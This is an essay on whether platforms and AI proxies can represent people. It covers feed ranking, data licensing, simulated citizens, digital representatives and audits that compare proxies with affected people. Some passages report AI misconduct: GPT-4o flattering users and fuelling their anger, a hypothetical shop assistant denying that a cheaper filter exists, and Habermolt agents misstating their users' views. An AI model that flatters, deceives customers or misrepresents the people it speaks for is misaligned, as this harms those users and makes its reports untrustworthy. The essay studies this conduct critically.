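Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made of the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and partisanship, mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform that represented its users faithfully might therefore show them a more one-sided feed. The researchers avoided much of this by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, but a platform that did the same would be adding its own judgment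 about what is good for users.

The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. A "yes" given moments after reading a tweet is also not a very considered judgment, though it is probably more considered than a click.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept the model from being too agreeable. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

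Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's launch checks measured flattery. OpenAI chose to follow the users' reactions over the testers' concerns. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should, and began a full withdrawal on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

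On this account, a few employees predicted users' considered opinion better than the users' own ratings did. The account comes from the company, which gives no figures for how many people approved of the update or complained about it. But ratings could plausibly mislead, because a thumbs-up applies to only one reply. A woman may enjoy hearing that her business plan is brilliant and still not want a chatbot that praises every plan, because she could then learn nothing from its praise.

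OpenAI has since promised to hold back a launch over doubts like the testers', even when the user tests look good. It still has to infer what users want from their behaviour when it makes smaller decisions. In January 2026, it shortened the time that a ChatGPT model spent thinking at its standard setting because, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it had observed that users prefer faster responses. Users may well prefer them, but they notice a wait immediately and may never notice a mistake that a longer wait would have prevented. Those who disagreed could pick a longer setting, although OpenAI had accidentally shortened that one too and did not restore it until February.

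In March, OpenAI reduced another model's use of "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". These phrases invite another message, so they would look successful to anyone counting messages. The origin of the phrasing is unclear.

Advertising could give a company more reason to interpret long sessions as satisfied ones, because it would earn more when people stay longer. SlashGear's *4 Big Changes Coming To ChatGPT In 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed plans in January to test advertisements in the United States. OpenAI's commitment not to optimise for unhelpful time online also covers revenue, but the company judges which time online is helpful.

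Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) proposes a different test. The company's model, Claude, may let people rely on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to become a better programmer probably does. This is the substituted judgment standard from medicine. Claude can guess wrong, as a patient's relative can, but unlike a relative whose patient can't communicate, it can ask the person what she wants.

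### A shop that hides the cheaper option

A business that deploys a chatbot decides what its customers have come for, and sometimes the business will be right to overrule what they type. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a tutoring company tells the model to give hints instead of solutions, and a 14- or 15-year-old asks for the full solution anyway. The model should keep giving hints. This might annoy the student at first, but they might be grateful by the time of the exam.

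OpenAI calls these businesses developers, and Anthropic calls them operators. Both let them customise a model within limits.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions come first | OpenAI's fixed rules, then the business's instructions, then the user's | Usually Anthropic's, then the business's, then the user's, but not as a strict ranking |
| What the business may change | Topics, products promoted, political viewpoint, and even the default against lying | Default behaviour, persona, and how far users can adjust either |
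| How the model treats an odd instruction | It follows the instruction unless a higher rule forbids it | It asks whether a legitimate business might plausibly want this, and is less trusting the more harm could result |
| What users keep | Fixed rules, including one against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance | Some entitlements that no business can override |

The OpenAI column describes the October 2025 edition of the rules. OpenAI revised them that December and again in August 2026, but its summaries of those revisions mention no change to what businesses may do.

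Suppose a kitchen shop sells two water filters that fit the same jug, one for $80 and one for $50. The shop tells its AI assistant to recommend the $80 filter, and a customer asks if there is anything cheaper. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should tell her about the $50 filter. By default, it should not lie, which includes not withholding information that would materially change her understanding. A business can override this default only with an explicit instruction, and an instruction to promote one product does not explicitly permit the assistant to conceal another.

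So the shop adds a line: "Never reveal the $50 filter. If asked, say you don't know of one." OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a business may hide which model its chatbot, Fred, uses. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the approved answer is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." By analogy, the shop's assistant could claim not to know of a cheaper filter. OpenAI warns that using a model to mislead people may violate its usage policies. A false statement about prices might also break consumer law, and if it did, a fixed rule could apply. The customer's protection would then depend on somebody recognising the deception, and she can't see the shop's instructions.

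Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. Claude should assume that the airline doesn't want to seem to predict delays, and should tell a customer who asks about the weather that it can't discuss it. If Claude treated the shop's instruction the same way, it wouldn't bring up the $50 filter unasked, but a customer who asked would learn there was something it couldn't discuss and could then look along the shelf. Denying that the filter exists would be harder to defend under Anthropic's test, because the shop has no evident reason for the denial except to make her pay $30 more.

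The shop already knows that its customer wants the cheaper filter, so better information about her would not help. Only a rule limiting what the shop can ask for would help.

### Licensing users' posts

When Reddit was preparing to sell shares in early 2024, it told investors it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. It licensed posts to Google and, that May, to OpenAI. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, made agreements with the same two companies in 2024.

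Neither platform needed to ask the people who wrote the posts. Reddit's terms give it a broad licence to reuse them, and Stack Overflow's contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence that lets others reuse their answers with credit and share them on the same terms. As with academic publishers, the platforms' power came from terms that most contributors had accepted before anyone offered to pay for training data.

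Some Stack Overflow users deleted or defaced their answers after the company's deal with OpenAI. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. It had a fair reason, since other programmers relied on the answers, but restoring them left the protesters without an effective way to refuse.

Lost income was probably not their main complaint. Reddit had about 73 million daily users when it disclosed its licences, so dividing the $203 million equally would have given each user less than $3. A volunteer who has spent thousands of hours moderating a forum has a stronger claim to a share, and may care more about having a say.

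In the Reddit blackout of June 2023, moderators made their forums private to protest against charges for access to the site's data, which threatened to close popular independent apps. Ajmani and colleagues write that the moderators of more than 8,000 forums were protesting against Reddit's new relationships with AI companies, but the licences with Google and OpenAI came the following year. The charges were connected to AI, because Reddit's chief executive had said that he wanted AI companies to pay for the data. Still, the blackout is poor evidence of what moderators thought about AI training.

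Ajmani's interviews are better evidence, though there were only twelve. Ajmani and colleagues describe participation as a ladder in which people must be informed before they can consent, and must be able to consent before they can have *agency*, the capacity to influence what happens to their data or work.

The volunteer moderator who had to choose between leaving her community and letting developers have its data was informed, partly because she was also a researcher, but she said that many of her fellow moderators were not. Her knowledge gave her no more control than they had. She told the interviewers, "You almost don't want to admit that your work is being exploited."

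Consent can also lapse when the work changes. Recruiters told a commercial content moderator that her job might be slightly challenging, and showed her samples. She then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country, and could not decline them. She regained some influence only by organising, and set up a support group for other moderators. A mental-health specialist who labelled therapy sessions for an AI company had a much better experience. She was glad to be helping therapists, and her employer let her turn down a session she found too distressing and receive another without giving up the job.

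A platform could offer its members a similar choice by letting them keep posting but exclude their posts from training. One researcher in the study suggested that platforms let each person opt in or out. The volunteer moderator thought companies could do this but would not, because nothing obliges them to.

Reddit has a better claim to represent its users when it defends their right to delete their posts. In 2025, it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had collected posts without permission, and argued that Reddit's licences require AI companies to respect deletions. A woman who deletes a post about her illness can't make every AI developer delete it too, but Reddit may be able to. She might still have preferred that Reddit never license the post.

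### Whether users can leave

Platforms have a reasonable case for speaking for their users. They see people who never answer surveys, including those pollsters can't reach or whose language pollsters don't speak. They can also react quickly. OpenAI, for example, noticed a problem within two days of the GPT-4o release.

Having many users supports a platform's claim to speak for them less than it seems to. If half of all users approve of a feature, a random survey of 1,000 users will typically miss the true share by about 1.6 percentage points, while a random sample of a million usage records will miss it by only about 0.05 points. But if clicks overstate approval by five points, the estimate from a million records will still be off by about five points, and the survey will usually be closer. Usage records also omit people who have stopped using the product and non-users it affects.

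The other argument is that a platform that misrepresents its users will lose them. OpenAI gives businesses wide latitude partly because it trusts that those that impose excessive restrictions will be "less competitive in an open market". It adds that people can always turn to its own products for a transparent experience. That helps the filter customer somewhat, although ChatGPT may not know what the shop has in stock.

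The threat of leaving keeps the shop honest only if enough customers would act on it. Suppose the shop makes $10 on the $50 filter and $30 on the $80 one, and consider only customers who would buy the cheaper filter if they knew about it. Assume they all pay $80 unless they discover the trick and go elsewhere. If a share *q* of them leave, the shop earns an average of $30(1 − *q*) per customer by hiding the cheaper filter, and $10 by showing it. Hiding it is more profitable as long as fewer than two-thirds leave. If only one customer in five finds out, the shop earns more by hiding the filter even if everyone who finds out leaves.

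Repeat business makes honesty more profitable. If each customer who stays will bring in another $100 of profit over the years, the shop earns 130(1 − *q*) per customer by hiding the filter and 110 by being honest, so hiding it stops paying once about 15% leave. If the one in five who find out all leave, the shop does better to be honest. But if only half of them have another shop to go to, 10% leave and deception is more profitable again. Competition therefore protects customers only if they can detect what the business did and find a better alternative, and a hidden instruction makes detection difficult even in a crowded market.

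People also have to accept or reject a service as a whole. A Twitter user who disliked the political tweets the algorithm showed her could reasonably have stayed for everything else, and the company would have counted her as satisfied. Twitter did let her switch to the chronological feed without leaving, though.

Users of GPT-4o had less choice. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still used it, according to a company figure reported by SlashGear. Even if ChatGPT had only the 500 million weekly users it had in April 2025, that would be half a million people. The figure doesn't show that everyone else preferred the newer models, because many people use whatever the service offers by default. Someone attached to GPT-4o couldn't get it back by switching to another company's chatbot. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface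 for the time being, but that was little help to most people who just wanted to chat.

Leaving is hardest for people who have put the most into a platform. When Reddit's moderators closed their forums in 2023 to protest new API fees, they could do so only while Reddit left them in charge. The company told those who held out that it could replace them, and it kept the fees. Quitting in protest also does not undo the training of models that have already learned from a moderator's posts.

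## Can AI models stand in for people?

Platforms at least have records of what their users did, but a developer or a government can have a language model answer as people might even when those people have left no record. Language models already rate outputs in training and predict patients' treatment choices, and some researchers and companies want them to answer for citizens too.

There are two main ways to use AI models as stand-ins for people. A *simulated population* consists of invented people. The developer gives a model a short biography, such as that of a 62-year-old farmer who left school early, records its answer to a question, and repeats this with hundreds of other biographies. Invented people can't correct the model's answers, so the only check is whether the totals match a survey of real people. A *digital representative* speaks for one named person, who can read what it said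 and correct it. *Digital twins* fall in between, because they imitate real people, but those people usually have no say over the answers.

### Simulated citizens

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated population with a real one. The simulated population consisted of 640 invented South Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a written life story. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, answered eight policy questions about the environment and the low birth rate for each of them. Thousands of real people had already answered these questions in two national surveys.

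Across demographic groups, the model's answers differed from the survey's by an average of 29 percentage points. The simulated respondents also agreed with each other far too often. Nearly all the simulated Koreans preferred flexible work for parents over higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. Only 11% preferred family tax breaks over cash, compared with 56% of real respondents.

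On average across questions, the simulation was off by 31 points, while guessing "50%" every time would have been off by about 9. The guess does well partly because real Koreans were fairly evenly divided on these questions, but a policymaker would still have had a more accurate picture by assuming an even split than by running the simulation.

The simulation got the totals wrong, and it also failed to show which groups were more supportive of a policy. In 110 comparisons between groups, it matched the direction of the survey difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in the other 10. Some of the survey differences were small enough to be noise, but the simulation did no better on the 39 that exceeded five points, matching 14 and reversing 19.

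More detail about each person didn't help. With only sex, age, education and region, the average error by question was 30 points, about the same as with a full life story. Five other models were 23 to 31 points off, and none got the direction right in most comparisons. GPT-6-sol was no more accurate than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. Jang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may understate what the newer ones can do.

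The invented citizens also debated in groups of six, with three on each side. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% changed sides over three rounds. Most of this change didn't require anyone else's arguments, since 39% to 44% still changed sides when each citizen could see only their own earlier remarks, and in five of the six models the groups ended up in nearly the same place. Other citizens did affect some individual groups, mainly on the one question that had divided the simulated population.

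A single line of the prompt had a much larger effect. When Jang and colleagues reminded each GPT-6-sol agent of its starting position before it first spoke, almost none changed sides. A reader would not have noticed this from the transcripts, because debates in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well for justification, respect and responsiveness as those in which nearly half did.

### A poll with a known result

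In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors. Its members answered surveys before receiving any information, after studying the issue, and after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 AI agents from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real people in the first survey, and took the agents through a shorter version of the process.

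| Stage | Real panel in favour of resuming | Agents in favour, across six models |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

*Shares are of those who chose a side.*

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but with each of the six models, most simulated agents ended up opposing it. A government that had relied on the simulation would have reported the wrong verdict. Each model gave the real outcome correctly when asked directly. Giving the plant a fictional name, in case recall of the real outcome was interfering, brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

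The agents were better at comparing groups this time. Where real groups differed by more than five points, the models put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, perhaps because the agents' profiles now included a political party. The agents had only two short summaries and three rounds of discussion, while the panel had three days with experts, so it isn't fair to compare how their views changed. That difference doesn't explain the errors in the first survey, which was taken before any discussion.

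### Flattened groups

Simulated people from the same group also resemble one another too closely. On the surveys' original questions about the environment, two real Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two options 4% to 8% of the time, while two Koreans simulated by GPT-6-sol did so 46% to 47% of the time.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, found the same problem in four models from 2023. They compared the models' written answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities. Almost every model gave less varied answers than people did for almost every identity. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often wrote about having their pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant said that either "he" or "they" was fine.

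The models also tended to describe some groups as outsiders imagine them. When one model spoke as someone with impaired vision, its answer on immigration began with regret that it couldn't see the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which rarely identifies who wrote it. Passages that mention blind people are often written by sighted people. The same thing happens with human proxies, as when relatives of autistic people call for medical treatment while autistic people ask for accommodation and less stigma. A model that learns mostly from the relatives' writing will repeat their coverage error.

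Wang and colleagues blame the lack of variety on training that rewards a model for predicting likely text. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that predicted text perfectly would express an opinion 30% of the time if 30% of writers held it. Later training towards preferred answers may matter more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had a lot of this training, tended to cover only three of five possible answers in 100 attempts. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output made the output incoherent before it became as varied as people's answers.

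Developers can also add variety. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, had groups of five AI agents discuss 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents' opinions were initially about a third as spread out as the human participants'. This is unsurprising, since most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions. But groups that mixed different companies' models still reached only about half the human spread. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on clusters of real survey answers. Their opinions were then more spread out than people's, but discussion did not bring their policy preferences closer together, although it had done so in the human assemblies.

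### Copies of real people

A model might do better if given detailed information about one real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions to create a "digital twin", then asked the participant and the twin new questions. Their 19 studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

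| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Those facts and the other answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. Giving the twins hundreds of personal answers barely raised this score. It did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher ones, but the correlation remained weak.

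Twins are not much better at estimating a population's average. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average was about as precise as the average of ten people's answers. A developer may therefore learn as much by asking ten randomly chosen users as by asking more than a thousand twins.

Interviews may work better than questionnaires. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites interview-based agents that scored 0.83 on a long-running American social survey, compared with 0.74 for agents given only demographic facts. Each score is the agent's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that gets 66% right scores about 0.83. Peng and colleagues warn that in an earlier study of digital twins built from two-hour interviews, outsiders couldn't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

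### The same decision in different words

A digital representative takes part in a decision, so predicting a person's answers is not quite its job. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose that it succeeds if the group's decision comes out as it would have with the person present. Their measure of failure is

max over *τ* and *Q* of the gap between E[*Q*(outcome with the people)] and E[*Q*(outcome with the models)]

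Here *τ* is the procedure that turns what everyone says into a decision, *Q* scores how good the decision is for each participant, and E is the average over repeated runs. A perfect representative scores zero. Because the formula takes the maximum, the representative has to work under every procedure and scoring method being considered.

Jarrett and colleagues show that an exact copy of a person always passes this test, and that a representative that says different things can also pass if the differences don't affect the result. In their experiment, someone commenting on a proposed wealth tax warned that a severe tax would drive rich people abroad. A small model trained to represent her left out this warning, which was her only objection, and wrote that it agreed with the group's draft and that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well". The model still passes the test if including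 her objection would not have changed the result.

She might not agree, especially if other people can read what the model wrote in her name. The test can also miss problems when many people send representatives. If 60 of 100 people support a rule, replacing any one supporter with a representative that votes against it doesn't change the outcome, so each representative would pass the test on its own. But if 15 of the supporters' representatives vote against the rule, it fails by 55 to 45.

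The experiment used records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, everyone criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues replaced only the criticisms, using a model that could read each person's real opinion on the question and what that person had written about other questions.

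When models trained for the task replaced either one person or the whole group, the participants' estimated agreement with the final statement hardly changed. Untrained models did significantly worse. But when an AI judge compared the final statements, replacing one person made little difference even with the weakest model, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. Replacing everyone is therefore the more demanding test.

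This is good evidence that a model can react to a draft on behalf of someone who has already given an opinion, but much weaker evidence that it can speak for someone who hasn't. Another model estimated how much participants would agree with each statement, and nobody asked the participants. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulations and do not advocate using them in place of "human accountability in decision-making".

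### Agents with real users

On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents deliberate on behalf of real users (Low, Duys and colleagues, *HABERMOLT*, 2026). An agent interviews its user and saves what it learns. It then checks for new discussions on a schedule the user sets, and joins those where it judges it knows enough about the user's views. It writes an opinion, may propose a consensus statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. The user can edit or withdraw any of this, and the site then recalculates the result.

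Agents that wrote opinions without consulting their users tended to sound alike. Their opinions had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, on a measure where 1 is the maximum. Opinions written after an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is".

Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 that agents wrote alone, and users who complete an interview may have more unusual views. The opinions may also be similar because users agree with one another. But agents with longer notes about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions, which suggests that the model's own habits were making up for what the agents didn't know about their users.

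Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, 8 had ever revised one. Many of the other 83 may never have looked at what their agents said, so the revision rate alone can't be used to determine how often agents misrepresented their users. If everyone who finds a mistake corrects it, and all 91 users checked, the agents misrepresented about 9% of them. If only one in five checked, 44% of those who did found a mistake, and if one in ten checked, 88% did.

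Even users who complain may not save a correction. Users told an agent what was wrong in 12 exchanges, and in 3 of these they gave up without saving a new version. One of them had objected that Soviet central planning failed, and the agent's rewrite conceded the point but still argued for a world government.

Other users wanted their agents to sound less certain, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". Habermolt's instructions that agents open with a clear claim and avoid words such as "however" may have caused some of these problems. About half the complaints followed an email that pointed users to opinions likely to be wrong, so the complaints don't show how often agents generally misrepresent people.

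A more charitable reading of the silence is that a user who lets her agent join discussions without her has chosen not to be bothered, and may accept a few mistakes in return. That suggests she accepts the arrangement, but it doesn't show that she agrees with an opinion she has never read. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, think people don't bother to check when a discussion won't change anything that matters to them. If so, users would probably check more often before a real decision, though an agent that joins dozens of discussions also gives its user dozens of opinions to read. If she corrects the agent's notes, that changes only what it writes afterwards, so anything it has already said in other discussions stays as it was.

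### Filling the empty chair

The best argument for AI proxies is that the people they represent would often have no say otherwise. Citizens' assemblies are slow and expensive, and most people are never invited to one. Low and Duys want agents to take part where decision-makers would otherwise consult nobody, not to replace people who already participate. A shift worker who can't attend a meeting might well prefer an imperfect agent to no representation.

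An AI proxy also has to speak at the right times. *Speak for Me* (2026) tested proxies on recordings of real meetings, treating one participant as absent. Standard proxies stayed silent at 51.4% of the points where that person could properly have spoken. They responded when somebody called the person's name but missed less obvious openings.

AI models may be more useful for suggesting arguments than for reporting opinions. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this with 19 students discussing how to make their campus more sustainable. A program listened to the conversation, invented people the decision might affect, and wrote what they might say. The students had overlooked local businesses. After reading the objections of an invented shop owner, they decided to ask a panel of experts what the policies would cost small firms.

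This use demands much less of the model, because the students could judge for themselves whether cost was a reasonable concern without knowing how many shop owners shared it. Jang and colleagues also think finding arguments is a more promising use than simulating a public, though they couldn't test whether their agents' arguments covered those real people would make. Some of the questions in the student assembly were too general to help, and one student feared the program would become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". For example, the program often invented university maintenance workers, although real ones worked on the same campus.

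*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) considers a more ambitious role for AI models. A model that has learned from people in many social positions might judge fairness from a "view from everywhere", without a personal stake in the answer. Neuman also warns that one moderate answer can hide disagreement between groups with incompatible values.

Even an accurate model may not be entitled to speak for people. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that nobody should simulate a population without its participation, or without someone accountable for the result. Requiring participation would remove much of simulation's cost advantage, since a government that has already brought people together could ask them the question directly.

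Habermolt's users chose to have an agent and can dismiss it, so it has a stronger claim to represent them than any simulated population does. That claim is strongest for opinions the user has read. When the agent ranks compromises the user has never seen, it makes concessions for her based on an old interview. Low and Duys accept that an agent whose user never corrects it ends up reflecting the company that built its model. If thousands of users rely on the same model, apparent broad agreement among their agents could mostly reflect that model's tendencies.

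## How can a process detect that its proxies have diverged?

Proxies who agree with one another may still be wrong about the people they represent. To detect divergence, a developer has to ask some of the affected people the questions it asked the proxies, and compare the answers.

### The paired-sample audit

A *paired sample* is a set of identical questions put both to proxies and to affected people. Suppose a developer pays adult reviewers to flag chatbot replies that would harm teenagers. An audit of the reviewers would go in this order:

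1. Define who is affected before collecting any answers. Here that means teenagers who use the chatbot and probably some who have stopped, because a list of current users omits anyone it drove away.
2. Draw teenagers at random from that group, without the reviewers' help. If a youth organisation that advises the reviewers nominated them, the audit could repeat the coverage error it was meant to find.
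3. Show both sides the same replies, with the same instructions, and don't let either see the other's answers.
4. Count missed harm and amplified harm separately.
5. Break the results down by subgroups chosen in advance.

In an invented example, the audit covers 400 replies. One reviewer and one teenager judge each reply, with a different teenager every time.

| | Teenager flags it | Teenager doesn't | Total |
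|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 120 (30%) | 48 (12%, amplified harm) | 168 (42%) |
| Reviewer doesn't | 16 (4%, missed harm) | 216 (54%) | 232 (58%) |
| Total | 136 (34%) | 264 (66%) | 400 |

Reviewers flag 42% of replies and teenagers flag 34%, a net gap of 8 points. But they disagree about 16% of replies, because reviewers alone flag 12% (amplified harm) and teenagers alone flag 4% (missed harm). The net gap is smaller than the total disagreement because it subtracts one from the other. If each had been 8%, the net gap would have been zero, but they would still have disagreed about 16% of replies.

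The audit can't show which side is right. A reviewer who knows how adults groom children may see a danger that a 14-year-old doesn't. The developer can read the 48 replies that only reviewers flagged and ask the reviewers for their reasons. It couldn't do this if it knew only the 8-point gap.

A difference in procedure can make the comparison unreliable. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated under the same instructions. The two panels' average ratings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07 on the four qualities rated. But the experts rated each summary twice, seeing one another's first scores before the second round, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. The panels may therefore have diverged because of who was on them or because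 of how the researchers collected their ratings.

An audit can also ask reviewers to predict what the teenagers will say. Any difference between a reviewer's own answer and her prediction is deliberate, so it belongs to the interest term. The difference between her prediction and the teenagers' answers combines the information and coverage errors. Separating those two errors would require a third set of answers, from the teenagers the reviewers normally hear from.

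The auditor should also choose the measure of agreement in advance. In the study of YouTube comments by Weerasooriya and colleagues, Democrats were slightly better than independents at predicting what would offend Republicans. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same collection with three other measures, and independents did better on all of them. An auditor who picked the measure after seeing the results could have declared either group the better proxy.

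Comparing subgroups can reveal a divergence that overall figures hide. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) studied safety judgments from 104 Americans who each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Neither age nor gender alone made a clear difference. But White men agreed with one another more than with everyone else, and they called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. White women agreed with one another less than with other people. Only nine White men took part, so the results are a good reason to recruit more of them but too weak to support a rule.

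Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), four of ten groups seemed to have a distinctive view of harm, but only Black raters still did after a correction for the number of tests.

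The process also needs to recruit extra people from small subgroups. If a tenth of the 400 teenagers belonged to one minority, an 8-point gap among those 40 would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

### The noise floor

Teenagers also disagree with one another, so some of the 16% would remain even if the reviewers were teenagers. To find out how much, the developer can recruit twice as many teenagers, split them in half at random, and have both halves judge the same 400 replies. The disagreement between the halves is the *noise floor*.

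Suppose the two halves disagree about 10% of replies, with about 5% in each direction. Missed harm of 4% is then no more than one would expect from another group of teenagers, but amplified harm of 12% is more than twice the expected 5%. The developer has good evidence that reviewers overreact to some replies, but little evidence that they overlook harm in others.

If the halves had disagreed about 16% of replies, the amount of disagreement with reviewers would have been ordinary, but its direction would still be suspicious. Random noise should split 64 disagreements roughly evenly, and would produce a split as uneven as 48 to 16 less than once in a thousand audits.

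Disagreement among teenagers is a meaningful floor only if the groups being compared are the same size. A majority vote of five reviewers is steadier than one teenager's answer, so using the disagreement between two single teenagers as the floor would make the reviewers look better than they are.

A proxy can also beat the floor without understanding the people it represents. A reviewer who always gives the majority's answer will agree with a randomly chosen teenager more often than two random teenagers agree with each other, for the same reason that always predicting refusal beats projecting onto a random patient. To catch this, the developer needs several teenagers' answers to each reply, so it can compare the share who object with the share the reviewers predict.

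Checking that each panel of raters is consistent doesn't show whether the panels agree with each other. In Narayanan's data, one crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, and both the crowdworkers and the experts would have passed a reliability test. Yet the two panels' average ratings barely correlated. The panels seem to have been measuring different things, since the experts' scores depended partly on which program had written a summary and the crowdworkers' depended more on which article it summarised. An AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at no more than 0.07 with the crowdworkers', so its developer could have reported that it agreed with people or that it didn't, depending on the panel.

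Baseline disagreement between proxies can be high even when they are professionals. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree about whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. A developer that consults only one psychiatrist as a proxy may mainly learn that person's opinion, which other psychiatrists may not share.

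Some of the noise comes from people who answer the same item differently when they see it again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring this by repeating a small subset of items, which adds little work.

Often the same people rate many items, and then the auditor must keep each person's answers together. Prabhakaran and colleagues do this by shuffling labels. Applied to the reviewers, their method would go like this:

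1. Measure the gap between teenagers and reviewers.
2. Leave every person's answers as they are, but reassign the labels "teenager" and "reviewer" among the people at random.
3. Measure the gap again, and repeat this many times.
4. Count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. If this happens more than 5% of the time, by the usual convention the real gap could be noise.

Treating every rating as independent makes researchers too confident. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two AI models using real ratings of social media comments. 500 ratings seemed enough to show which model was more accurate when they ignored that the same people had rated whole batches, but they needed 2,500 once they accounted for it. Many datasets don't record who gave each rating,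 so nobody can make this adjustment afterwards.

### Correcting many proxy answers with a few direct ones

Once an audit has measured how far proxies are off, the developer can use that figure to correct answers it has collected only from proxies. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how to do this when the cheap answers come from a machine-learning model. The same arithmetic applies to human proxies, and survey statisticians used a version of it long before:

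Estimate = proxy average on the large set + average of (direct − proxy) on the paired set

Suppose the reviewers have also judged 10,000 other replies and flagged 40% of them. On the 400 paired replies, the teenagers' flag rate was 8 percentage points lower than the reviewers'. Subtracting that difference from 40% gives a corrected estimate that teenagers would flag about 32% of replies.

The teenagers' own 34% is also a fair estimate, but a less precise one. The reviewers flagged 42% of the paired replies and only 40% of the larger set, which suggests that the 400 happened to include slightly more troubling replies than usual. The correction allows for this. The margins of error, at the usual 95% level, are

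- corrected estimate: 1.96 × √(0.1536/400 + 0.24/10,000), or about 4.0 points
- direct answers alone: 1.96 × √(0.2244/400), or about 4.6 points

The 0.2244 is 0.34 × 0.66, the variance of the teenagers' yes-or-no answers. The 0.1536 is the variance of the differences between their answers and the reviewers', which is smaller because the difference is zero for 84% of replies. The 0.24 is the variance of the reviewers' answers, which matters little when there are 10,000 of them. With the correction, 400 teenagers give about as precise an answer as 550 would without it. The reviewers' uncorrected 40% would have been about 8 points too high, with a margin of error of only 1 point.

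This method corrects the average but not the individual decisions, because the developer learns that reviewers flag too many replies but not which ones. If the paired results are typical, the reviewers and a teenager would still disagree on about 1,600 of the 10,000 replies.

Poor proxies can make the basic correction less precise than the direct answers alone. With the same 8-point gap, this happens once the two sides disagree about more than roughly 22% of replies. In the comparison by Suvarna and colleagues, insiders and outsiders disagreed more often than that.

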